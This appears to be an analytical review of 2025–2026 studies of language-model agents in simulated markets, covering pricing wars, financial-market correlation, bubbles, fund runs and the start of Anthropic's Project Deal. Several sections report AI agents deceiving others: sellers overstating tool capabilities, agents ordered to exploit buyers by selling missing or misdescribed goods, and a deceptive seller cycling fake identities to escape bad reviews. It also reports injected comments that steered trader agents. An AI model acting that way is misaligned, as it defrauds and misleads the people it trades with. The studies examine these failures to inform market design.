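Businesses in Magentic's market could not change their descriptions after seeing what sold. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) let sellers do this with ten real data-collection tools that all advertised Amazon data. Before each of 19 rounds, a seller agent for each tool could rewrite the tool's description, with the sole aim of getting it selected more often. Buying agents based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then chose a tool for each of 360 questions. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew which ones could supply the answers.

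All five models tested as sellers came to overstate what their tools could do. Four exaggerated only mildly, and buyers did about as well as before. The sellers based on Gemini 3.8 Flash copied the most popular descriptions until nearly all the tools sounded alike. Buyers then mostly picked whichever tool came first in a randomly ordered list, and their success rate fell from 89 per cent to about 30 per cent, close to the 28 per cent expected from choosing at random.

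Stronger buying agents would hardly have helped, because they had only the descriptions to go on, and these no longer distinguished the tools. When the researchers added an instruction to claim only what the tools returned, the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly. A dishonest vendor would leave that instruction out, so Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms publish their own records of what each tool returns.

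Ratings and a trading history may not be enough to keep sellers honest. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran second-hand markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, with lasting inventories and reviews. They then copied each market and had 20 of its agents trade for another week, either with ordinary instructions or with orders to exploit the others. When these agents had orders to exploit, 33.4 per cent of their agreed sales went through although the item was missing or in worse condition than advertised. Even with ordinary instructions, the figure was 15.4 per cent. The orders to exploit raised average earnings for the week from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of goods the agents never had. A week may be too short for bad reviews to reduce a seller's earnings much.

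## Agent Bazaar: price collapse and fake sellers in simulated markets

The dishonest sellers in BazaarBench kept the same accounts throughout, so their bad reviews stayed with them. Bad reviews do less harm to a seller that can open a new account whenever buyers stop trusting the old one. In *Agent Bazaar*, the Princeton researchers Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated such a seller, an agent with up to nine identities in a used-car market. They also simulated a market without deception, in which five firms sold the same product and often drove each other into bankruptcy.

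### A year of trading for five firms

Each firm was a language-model agent that started with $500. Every day for 365 days it set a price and bought stock at $1 a unit. An average of about 30 customers arrived each day. Each customer compared the prices of a few randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm whose cash fell below zero left the market for good.

A firm's daily profit was

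profit = P × units sold − c × units bought − f − τ × cash,

where P is its price, c the $1 unit cost, f a fixed overhead of $2, and τ a 5 per cent tax on the cash it holds. Without the tax, a firm that buys and sells 10 units a day at $0.90 takes in $9, spends $12 and loses $3. Its $500 lasts about 167 days.

The tax makes the firm in the example run out of money much sooner. The formula applies the tax every day, so a firm with $500 pays $25 on the first day, over twelve times its overhead. After n days the firm has 560 × 0.95ⁿ − 60 dollars left, and it runs out on day 44. The tax also prevents firms from saving up for a price war. A firm that earns $5 a day after overhead ends up with about $100 however much it starts with, because at that level the tax takes the whole $5. Real firms don't face a daily charge this large, so the simulation is a poor guide to how quickly a price war would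 ruin them.

### Which models went bankrupt

Karten and colleagues ran the market three times with each of three models. These are the results when each customer compared three firms and nobody had told the firms to keep prices stable.

| Model | Bankruptcy rate | Bankrupt firms out of 15 | Average price at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 13 | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 10 | $3.69 |
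| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 0 | $1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below the cost of their stock. Most failed, and the survivors then charged more than three times the unit cost. The Sonnet firms settled on a steady price that kept all five in business.

Each rate comes from only three runs, and the firms within a run are not independent, because when one fails, its customers move to the others. If half of all Sonnet markets had a bankruptcy, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of seeing none in three runs. The gap between Sonnet and Gemini is probably real, but the gap between Gemini and GPT could easily be due to chance.

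Karten and colleagues point out that this price collapse is the opposite of the learned collusion in earlier pricing experiments. How a merchant sets up the model may explain part of the difference. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), language models sold identical goods in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Two agents could keep prices above the competitive level when each read the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. Prices moved towards that level when the agents instead worked from a summary of past results and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds.

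Short memory may explain why prices collapsed in Agent Bazaar even though firms set a new price every day and had access to some of their rivals' prices, which on this evidence might have kept prices up. The firms had only the last three days of their own history, while the GPT-4 sellers in Fish's experiment had up to 100 rounds and their own notes. With so little history, an agent may not detect that a price war has been making it poorer for weeks. Nobody has tested this explanation. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine such details of the set-up as well as the prompt and the model.

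### Why comparing more prices led to more bankruptcies

Firms failed more often when customers could compare more of them, which Karten and colleagues attribute to more aggressive undercutting. The table shows why undercutting paid better when customers compared more firms. It gives the average number of customers a day that each of the five firms would get if 30 customers arrived and all the firms' prices differed.

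| Firms each customer compares | Cheapest | Second | Third | Fourth | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lower price brings a firm no new customers if each customer looks at only one firm, but if customers compare all five, a firm that is one cent cheaper than the rest gets every sale.

Fixed overhead makes this worse. Five firms that share 30 customers equally must each charge at least $1.33 to cover their costs, but a single firm that serves all 30 can break even at $1.07. At $1.20, that firm would make $4 a day before tax while the other four sold nothing. With the cash tax, a firm that sells nothing and buys no stock goes bankrupt after 51 days. A firm could therefore fail without ever selling below cost, and ordinary competition among five firms with these costs would cause some of the bankruptcies.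 This makes sales below cost better evidence of bad pricing than bankruptcies are.

### Telling firms to hold their prices

The first remedy was to instruct an agent, called a "stabilizing firm", never to sell below its costs, not to follow competitors' price cuts, and to buy only as much stock as it expected to sell. The agent also reviewed its own best days before each decision.

When customers looked at one firm each, three stabilizing firms out of five were enough to keep bankruptcy rates at 0.20 or below for all three models. When customers compared three firms, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell to 0.07 only when all five firms followed the instructions. When customers compared all five, more than 65 per cent of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if all of them had the instructions, because a firm that holds its price loses all its customers to a slightly cheaper rival.

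Oddly, when customers compared three prices, more of GPT's firms failed with three stabilizing firms in the market (over 80 per cent) than with none (67 per cent). The difference is at least three firms out of 15 and may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the instructions helped.

### Is a group of price-holding firms a cartel?

One firm that refuses to sell at a loss is being prudent. If all five competitors have the same instruction not to follow prices down, legality depends on whether they agreed to adopt it. The case would be harder if a software company supplied the instruction to all of them as a default setting, much as RealPage supplied rent recommendations to competing landlords.

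Stabilizing firms, unlike Calvano's pricing programs, are told not to retaliate when a rival undercuts them, which makes high prices harder to sustain. Buyers may not notice the difference. In the markets that stayed stable, average prices ranged from $1.45 to $2.69, all above the $1.33 that five equal firms would need to cover stock and overhead, but below what the survivors charged after a collapse. An instruction limited to the firm's own costs would be much easier to defend than a shared target well above those costs, but the experiment does not separate the two.

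Agent Bazaar's overall measure of good behaviour, the Economic Alignment Score, would not detect a cartel either. It averages stability, integrity, welfare and profit, but it defines welfare as the market's survival rate and does not measure what customers pay. In the pricing market, five firms that quietly agreed on a steady, profitable price would score very well. A regulator using the score would need to add a measure of prices.

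### Used cars and fake sellers

The second market had twelve sellers and twelve buyers and ran for 50 rounds. One deceptive agent controlled none, three, six or nine of the sellers. All its cars were in poor condition, but it advertised them as better and wrote its listings in five styles so that they wouldn't look alike.

In each round, a buyer saw up to five listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and could buy at most one car. The buyer's gain was $50,000 times the car's quality, on a scale from 0.1 to 1, minus the price. A buyer who paid $45,000 gained $5,000 if the car was perfect and lost $40,000 if it was of the lowest quality, so one such fraud cancelled the gains from eight honest purchases.

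After a purchase, the buyer could upvote or downvote the seller, or abstain. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten votes. When a fake seller's reputation fell below 0.3, the deceiver dropped that identity and opened a new one with a reputation of 0.8. If the starting score counts as eight good votes out of ten, an identity could survive at least five bad votes. Five poor cars sold at $45,000 each would bring in $225,000.

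The buyers avoided most of the fraud. With three fake sellers, the deceiver took less than 5 per cent of all revenue, whichever model ran the buyers. With nine, it took between 10 and 17 per cent, although it controlled three-quarters of the sellers. Gemini buyers were more careful than Sonnet or GPT buyers, although Sonnet had done better than Gemini in the pricing market. Even so, if every car sold for $45,000, buyers as a group would lose money once fraud exceeded one purchase in nine, or about 11 per cent of revenue.

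Trade also shrank, from about ten bids a round with three fake sellers to six with nine, and buyers increasingly declined to buy anything. However, there were always twelve sellers in total, so each fake seller replaced an honest one. Some of the fall in trade may simply reflect the drop in honest sellers, from nine to three.

### Lemons

Karten and colleagues named this market after the model in *The Market for "Lemons"*, in which Akerlof (1970) showed that trade can stop when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not.

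Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and every car is worth 50 per cent more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody pays $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the better cars leave the market, and the average value falls to $3,750 for owners and $5,625 for buyers. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth at most 0.75p to a buyer, so no car sells. The gains from trade that are lost average $5,000 a car.

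In Akerlof's model, good cars disappear because their owners cannot get a fair price, even if nobody lies, but the honest sellers in Agent Bazaar had no way to leave. The simulation is closer to a later passage where Akerlof argues that the harm from dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money buyers lose.

He also lists institutions that help, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. Customers can retaliate against a brand by no longer buying from it, but fake identities take that power away. A guarantee is also worth little if the seller disappears within a week.

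### Sybils

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* gave forged "Sybil" identities their name and explained why they are hard to prevent. Without a trusted authority to check identities, the only direct way to establish that two strangers are different is to have them do something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. This fails when computing power is unequal, because an attacker whose machine is 100 times as powerful as the weakest honest participant's can pass as 100 participants. If the tests take place at different times, one machine can take them one after another and pass as any number of participants.

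Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not keep out fake members. If a newcomer needs five sponsors, an attacker who gets five fake members accepted can use them to sponsor as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that a large open system cannot realistically prevent this without a central authority. He was writing about networks of computers that share work and storage, but his argument doesn't depend on what the participants do.

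A marketplace can still make new identities less useful. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a model in which strangers meet repeatedly, can see each other's past conduct, and can change names for free. Anyone can then cheat, take a new name and pass for a newcomer. Established members can discourage this by treating newcomers badly until they have earned some trust, though this also penalizes honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that if a few people are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no other arrangement in their model produces substantially more cooperation.

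By that reasoning, a starting reputation of 0.8 in Agent Bazaar was very generous to the deceiver. A lower one would have reduced the value of a new identity, but it would also have put honest sellers who joined late at a disadvantage. Entry fees have a similar drawback because they exclude people with little money. A fee large enough to deter someone who can make $40,000 from one fraudulent sale would deter most honest private sellers too.

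Friedman and Resnick also propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once per marketplace and that does not reveal their name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends tying every agent to a verified principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same one. Both schemes need the kind of authority that Douceur considered unavoidable.

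### Can buyers protect themselves?

Karten and colleagues' remedy for the car market was a "Skeptical Guardian", a buyer instructed to compare the price with the usual range for the claimed quality, check the seller's reputation and learn from past purchases. With six fake sellers and buyers running on Gemini, it cut the deceiver's share of revenue by roughly 30 per cent without reducing trade much, and buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even.

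A poor car described and priced as perfect passes the price check, because the price matches the false description. The buyer can then rely only on the seller's reputation, which the seller can reset by taking a new identity.

Inspection would do more to make fraud unprofitable. In BazaarBench, Wang and colleagues recalculated sellers' earnings assuming that a buyer who inspects an item always notices if it is missing or worse than described, and refuses it. Agents told to exploit others then earned an average of $18.18 a week, almost the same as the $17.65 they earned with ordinary instructions. The assumption is optimistic for goods such as used cars, whose faults can be hard to see, and inspection can't protect buyers whose goods arrive by post after they have confirmed the sale.

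Two recent proposals limit the weight given to a stranger's reputation. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers by following chains of past payments outward from sellers the buyer already trusts. Fake accounts that pay only each other are not on any such chain, so even a thousand of them add nothing to a seller's rating. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, based on 66 million real payments by agents, manipulating the ratings cost the attacker 20 per cent of the buyers' total spending, which made it about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard system based on similarity between buyers. That cost would deter an attacker who hopes for a small profit, but not one who can take most of a buyer's money.

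*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the loss instead. Each participant states how much money they would risk on each party they trust, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits has room for it. Suppose a buyer trusts a broker with up to $100, and the broker trusts a dishonest seller with up to $50. The dishonest seller can invent 10,000 more sellers, but together they can take at most $50 from the buyer along that route. This again puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they cannot receive payments until somebody trusts them.

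### Training a small model

Karten and colleagues also tried to train a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion parameters, to behave better. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model takes part in many simulated markets and training makes it more likely to repeat choices that led to higher scores. The markets became harder as the model improved, with fewer stabilizing firms or more fake sellers.

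In the pricing market, its stability score rose from 0.39 to 0.64 when all five were stabilizing firms, and to 0.62 in training with mixed difficulty. Survival among the other firms, which had no instructions to keep prices stable, rose from zero to 68 per cent because the trained firms had stopped dragging prices down. Prices settled near $2, twice the cost of stock, so the question about cartels also applies to the trained model.

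In the car market, training raised the model's detection rate for fake sellers only from 88 to 92 per cent, and the model still bought from them 11 per cent of the time. It was also cautious with honest sellers, buying from them only 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

The trained model's combined score was 0.79, the highest of 20 models. Hermes 3, with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.72, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. Size was a poor predictor, since the small Mistral 7B scored 0.57 and the much larger Hermes 4 only 0.18. But the comparison favours the trained model, because only it had been trained on the two markets that the score measures. Its opponents in training also never changed. A deceptive agent that adapted to its behaviour might do much better, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test it against agents that adapt.

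### Eighteen traders and seven ways to keep them honest

A marketplace can also change the rules of exchange to make cheating impossible or expensive. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) compared seven such mechanisms in a market of 18 agents, all running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

The market had three goods and no money. Each agent could make only one of the goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that made two units, swapped them for one of each of the other goods and consumed those gained 6 − 2 = 4 points. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and give nothing back. Every agent was instructed to care only about its own point total.

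Each run lasted 200 rounds. Four disruptive agents, programmed always to cheat, joined in round 51, four more in round 101 and eight in round 151. From then on, they made up 16 of the 34 agents. The table shows average points per honest agent over the whole run, including a baseline in which agents could only send messages.

| Arrangement | How it works | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides ask it to | 1,556 |
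| Network rewiring | Agents can drop trading partners and request new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | A monitor warns, fines and suspends frequent cheats | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No formal mechanism | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Both sides sign, and whoever breaks the contract pays 6 points | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone can see a score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim pays 1 point to file, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 852 |
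| Private punishment | An agent spends 1 point to cost another agent 3 | 685 |

Mediation did 29 per cent better than messages alone. When both sides hand a trade to the mediator, neither can cheat, and the service is free. Agents used it for 57.8 per cent of their trades. The two punishment systems did worst. Agents preferred to let others bear the cost of punishing a cheat, and the filing fee and the fines for invalid complaints discouraged victims from complaining.

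Four of the seven mechanisms did worse than having no mechanism. The reputation score may have done badly because it changed slowly. Every agent started with the maximum score of 1.0, and each trade changed the score to 0.9 times its old value, plus 0.1 if the trade was honest. An agent that cheated in its first five trades still had a score of 0.59. Agents in every condition also kept records of how each partner had treated them, so the public score added little to what they knew about regular partners.

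The poor result for contracts conflicts with the earlier *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six language models in four simple games where each player gains by letting the others down. Recent models consistently did so when there was no mechanism to support cooperation, and contracts and mediation were the most effective remedies. In Ng and Shen's market, however, agents with contracts made only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. They had to propose, review and sign a contract before they could trade, which can be a serious burden over hundreds of trades even if it takes little effort in a single game. They also broke 21.3 per cent of the contracts that came due.

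### How mediation stood up to attack

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with saboteurs that also ran on DeepSeek-V3, and rewrote their instructions six times to make the saboteurs more harmful. General lies achieved little, because honest agents could check them against their records of past trades. Under the sixth version, the saboteurs mentioned a real trade and added a claim about motive that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They sent 1,099 of these messages, along with 766 attractive offers they never meant to honour.

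In the first 50 rounds after the saboteurs arrived, trades between honest agents were 28.5 per cent lower than in the run against simple cheats. Honest agents' total over the whole run fell by 13.3 per cent, to 1,350 points, but was still higher than with messages alone against simple cheats. Ng and Shen conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken".

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Each result comes from one run, and the first version of the saboteurs' instructions raised the honest agents' total by 14 per cent. Either those saboteurs accidentally helped the market or results vary that much by chance. If they do, chance could also explain the 13.3 per cent fall and mediation's 15 per cent lead over network rewiring. The evidence that the two punishment systems performed poorly is more convincing, because the gaps are larger. The saboteurs attacked only mediation, so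 it is unknown whether another mechanism would have resisted them better.

The agents voted on the mediator's rules at the start of the run, 50 rounds before the first saboteurs arrived. In an open market, attackers could be present for such a vote or run the mediator themselves. Mediation would also have done little for the car buyers in Agent Bazaar. It guarantees that both sides hand over what they promised, which is enough when every unit of a good is the same, but a mediator that cannot tell a poor car from a perfect one would still deliver the poor car.

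## Simulated financial markets with language-model traders

Cheating and price wars caused the failures in Agent Bazaar. A financial market can go wrong without either, if many honest traders make the same mistake at the same time. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee point out in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026) that it is too early for such effects to show up in data on whole markets, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulations.

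### What correlation does to a crowd

Traders' mistakes, like those of the buying agents that Hadfield and Koh describe, cancel out in the price only if they are independent. Suppose n traders each estimate what a share is worth. Each trader's error has variance s, and any two traders' errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors has n terms of size s, one for each trader, and n(n − 1) terms of size r × s, one for each trader paired with each other trader. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

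s × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r].

With 100 traders, this comes to 0.01s if their errors are independent and 0.505s if r is 0.5, so the correlated crowd is about as accurate as two independent traders. Even a very large crowd is only about as accurate as 1/r independent traders.

### Do stronger models trade more alike?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation for seven language models. Each model responded to 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between the price and the share's true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five answers per scenario and subtracted the part of each model's trades that followed the gap between price and value, which left the model's reaction to everything else.

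The remainders had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below about 0.010. That implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models, as in the example above. Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, whether the researchers measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by users' votes. Pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than other pairs. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause.

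That conclusion needs more evidence. Seven models make 21 pairs, and going by the paper's list of models, only three of those pairs are models from the same company. Each model also appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could shift the whole result. Weaker models may answer more erratically, which would lower their measured correlation with any other model. The remainder includes sensible reactions to analysts' views as well as errors. Two good traders would share those reactions, so the figure of 0.5 is a better measure of similarity than of shared mistakes.

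### The same traders with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues then simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single share. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The price moved with the balance of buy and sell orders. The language-model traders saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value.

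The price stayed closer to that value when there were more of these traders. When they made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded the most cautiously, so it corrected the price more slowly. The traders' similarity did no harm here, because traders who all see that a share is underpriced will all buy it, which pushes the price back towards its value.

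In another version, every agent read eight comments a round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120 and the price was still around 100, an agent that took a quarter off the estimate valued the share at 90 and sold. In markets made up entirely of language-model traders, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42 per cent of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 54 per cent of Haiku's and 68 per cent of Gemini's. With neutral comments, all of the three models' orders pushed it in the right direction.

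The experiment gives a good idea of how much damage shared misinformation can do. It is weaker evidence that more capable models make the damage worse, because it covered only three models. Every agent read the same comments by design, so their errors would have been correlated even if the models had been very different. Like prompt injections, the comments told agents what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the injections in Magentic Marketplace, but its successor often followed these comments, perhaps because a trader is supposed to consider market commentary.

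### A run on a fund

Investors can also act alike because they fear what the others will do. When investors leave a mutual fund, the fund may have to sell assets at a discount to pay them, and those who stay bear the loss. Anyone who expects many others to leave therefore has a reason to leave first. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, puts software in place of the investors in a standard model of such a run.

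The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem their share now, and the other 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise that money. If W investors redeem, each one who stays later receives

(50 − 1.25 × W) ÷ (50 − W) × 2θ,

where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the strength of the fund's investments. At a θ of 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. Staying is then the best choice if everyone else stays, and redeeming is the best choice if everyone else redeems. Below 0.5, redeeming is always better, and above about 0.76 staying is. Fear alone can cause a run only between those values.

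Some of the investors were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error like Calvano's pricing programs. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher, as if each of the others were equally likely to redeem or stay. The researchers then added a risk of default, so that the fund paid its full return with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to those who had stayed. Average payoffs did not change, but the programs now redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, even where staying was better whatever the others did.

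This happened because of how the programs learn. Each new result gets a weight of 10 per cent in a program's estimate of what staying is worth. Suppose θ is 0.8, everyone stays and the estimate is correct, at 1.60. Five defaults in a row reduce it to 1.60 × 0.9⁵, or 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The program then stays only in random trials, which become rarer as training goes on, so the estimate may never recover. This is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself once and then avoided even cold stoves. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the programs switched from redeeming to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower.

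The other investors were 30 separate copies of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Default risk hardly affected them, because they compared average payoffs correctly. They disagreed in the range where a run depends on fear, although their prompts were identical and the randomness setting was zero. At a θ of 0.55, staying becomes a losing choice once 13.3 others redeem, and the copies' calculations of this threshold averaged 13.6. But some copies stayed because they expected the rest to cooperate, while others redeemed because they expected caution or assumed even odds. Anand and colleagues regard this disagreement as a separate risk, because it makes the size of a run hard to predict.

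The disagreement also shows that the correlation in the formula is not fixed for a given model, because its copies can agree closely on what a share is worth and still differ about what other investors will do.

The copies agreed again when each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. When θ was 0.55, the value the researchers examined in detail, all 30 reasoned that the others would redeem if their readings fell below some cutoff, and behaved much as theory predicts. They may have been recalling this reasoning, since economists have studied such problems, called "global games", for decades, and some of the copies recognised the type. Real investors see news and falling prices, without a formula for their payoff. The researchers tried a plain-language prompt without formulas, but not in this version of the experiment.

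Removing every mention of funds and investing from the prompt led to fewer redemptions. Anand and colleagues suspect that training makes models cautious when money is involved. If so, every customer of the model would get the same caution.

### Do language models form bubbles?

People often push prices far above a share's value in laboratory markets, even when they have all the information they need to calculate it. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 markets of human traders with markets of 20 copies of a language model, using a share worth 14. A market's average price was typically about 21 away from that value with human traders, 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 5 with GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models. There were only three markets per model, but the difference from human traders is very large.

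Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found that many models do form bubbles in an experiment where forecasts drive the price. Six agents forecast the next price of a share for 50 periods, and the price in each period is

(average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the share's true value. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1. The agents earn money for accurate forecasts, so a shared forecast of 100 still earns them 93 per cent of the maximum.

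People formed bubbles in five of six such markets. Of the 15 language models, four formed them in every run and a fifth did in 40 per cent of runs. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, pushed the price to about 15 times the true value. Seven models formed no bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts, and three, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when a model is capable enough to project an accelerating trend but not to work out the true value and rely on it.

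Stronger models did not reliably calm a shared market. The researchers put six different models in one market, and bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the models had formed bubbles in single-model markets. When Gemini 3 Flash joined five copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, it soon stopped forecasting 60 and began to predict the others' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 a period, compared with 388 for each Qwen agent, and the bubbles grew and burst faster than in a market of Qwen agents alone. GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but more cautiously, and bubbles formed more slowly.

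These results complicate the case for having many different models in a market. Ross and colleagues worry about models that are too similar, but here models that behaved predictably on their own produced an unpredictable market when mixed. Saxena and colleagues tested only one mixture with such varied results, so it is unclear how common this effect is.

A trader's instructions can matter as much as its model. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock exchange where GPT-4o ran every trader, with roles such as market maker, speculator or optimist. The share was worth $28. Starting from $14, the price rose towards that value within 15 rounds, but starting from $56 it stayed far above it. Two of the eight traders were told to be optimistic and none were told to be pessimistic, which may explain much of the difference. The agents followed their instructions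 even when doing so lost them money. A popular trading prompt could therefore make many accounts act alike, whichever models they used.

### Why the models ignored the crowd

In Hansen and Lee's experiment, language models followed the crowd less than finance professionals had in a 2009 study. Traders dealt in an asset that was normally worth 50, but news sometimes made it worth either 0 or 100. When there was news, a trader received a private signal that was right 70 per cent of the time, and could also see what earlier traders had done. The professionals traded in line with their own signals in 51 per cent of decisions and went against them to follow the crowd in about 6 per cent. The language models' figures were 97 per cent and zero.

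This independence led the models to pass up profit. In one case, four of six earlier traders had bought, only one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its own signal, valuing the asset at 70 after a good one and 30 after a bad one. The correct values, which also took the earlier trades into account, were 96 and 83, so buying was the best choice after either signal. When the researchers guided the models towards the most profitable decisions, the models followed the crowd 47 per cent of the time. A firm that trades for profit has a strong incentive to give its agents such guidance, so the independence found at first may not last.

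The models also shared a sensitivity to the colours of the signals. When green marked good signals and red marked bad ones, nearly 99 per cent of their decisions matched the signals. With the colours reversed, only 51 per cent did, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad signals or sold on good ones. Associations learned from human writing are a plausible source of correlated mistakes, and testing a single trader with the usual colours would not reveal this one.

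### How far the results carry over

Most of these experiments gave the agents the true value of the asset or the figures to calculate it. Real shares have no such number, so a model that prices a laboratory asset correctly may still join a bubble in technology stocks. Some models may also have been familiar with the experiments. Several of those tested by Saxena and colleagues, including o3 and GPT-5 Mini, could identify the original study from its instructions, and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes cited the price formula without having been given it. The researchers argue that this familiarity does not explain their main findings, since no model could state how high the original bubbles had gone and most behaved unlike people. It could still explain why some of the stronger models forecast 60.

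Real markets also contain people, and language models are poor substitutes for them. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that models change their minds more often than people do, but in smaller steps. These errors may compound as a simulation continues, which the paper calls "simulation drift". Long simulations of markets with both people and AI agents would be especially vulnerable to it.

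Results depend so much on the model that they can go out of date quickly. In the forecasting experiment, o3-mini always produced a bubble and GPT-5 Mini never did when trading with copies of itself. All the models in these studies are weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Trials with real money have so far been small. Saxena and colleagues mention one by the company Nof1, which gave six models $10,000 each to trade in October 2025, and Lopez-Lira lists a strategy based on language models with $50 million under management. Neither is large enough to show how a market dominated by such traders would behave.

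The mechanisms in these studies are more likely than the numbers to carry over to real markets. The correlation formula applies to any traders, and the hot stove effect can occur in any program that learns from results and gradually stops experimenting. A regulator could reasonably use these studies to decide what to look for, but not to estimate the probability of a crash.

### Project Logos

On 4 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents will manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will also look for the causes of correlated decisions, examine whether such decisions amplify stress, and test ways to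 influence the agents' behaviour. BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report. It lists the project as ongoing and has not posted any results.

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or reliably anticipate the agents. His argument is a reason to run simulations early, since people can observe how agents behave in them without understanding their reasoning. But if he is right, agents that have learned how central banks respond may act differently in a real crisis than in a simulation. He recommends keeping some markets separate so that people can still run them if necessary.

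To make Logos realistic, the central banks would need to know which models investment firms use and with what instructions. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators collect data on the types of AI in use and how firms train them. Existing trading records lack this information. The audit trail that US regulators ordered after the 2010 crash can connect an order to a customer, but it doesn't record which model chose the trade, so investigators couldn't use it to tell whether a thousand customers had sold on the advice of the same model.

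## Project Deal: agents bargaining over real goods

Nobody owned the shares in those simulations, so nobody lost anything when an agent traded badly. In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long market in which agents bought and sold its employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The experiment also tested whether people notice when a weaker agent gets them a worse price.

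### How the market worked

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent. Each participant had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

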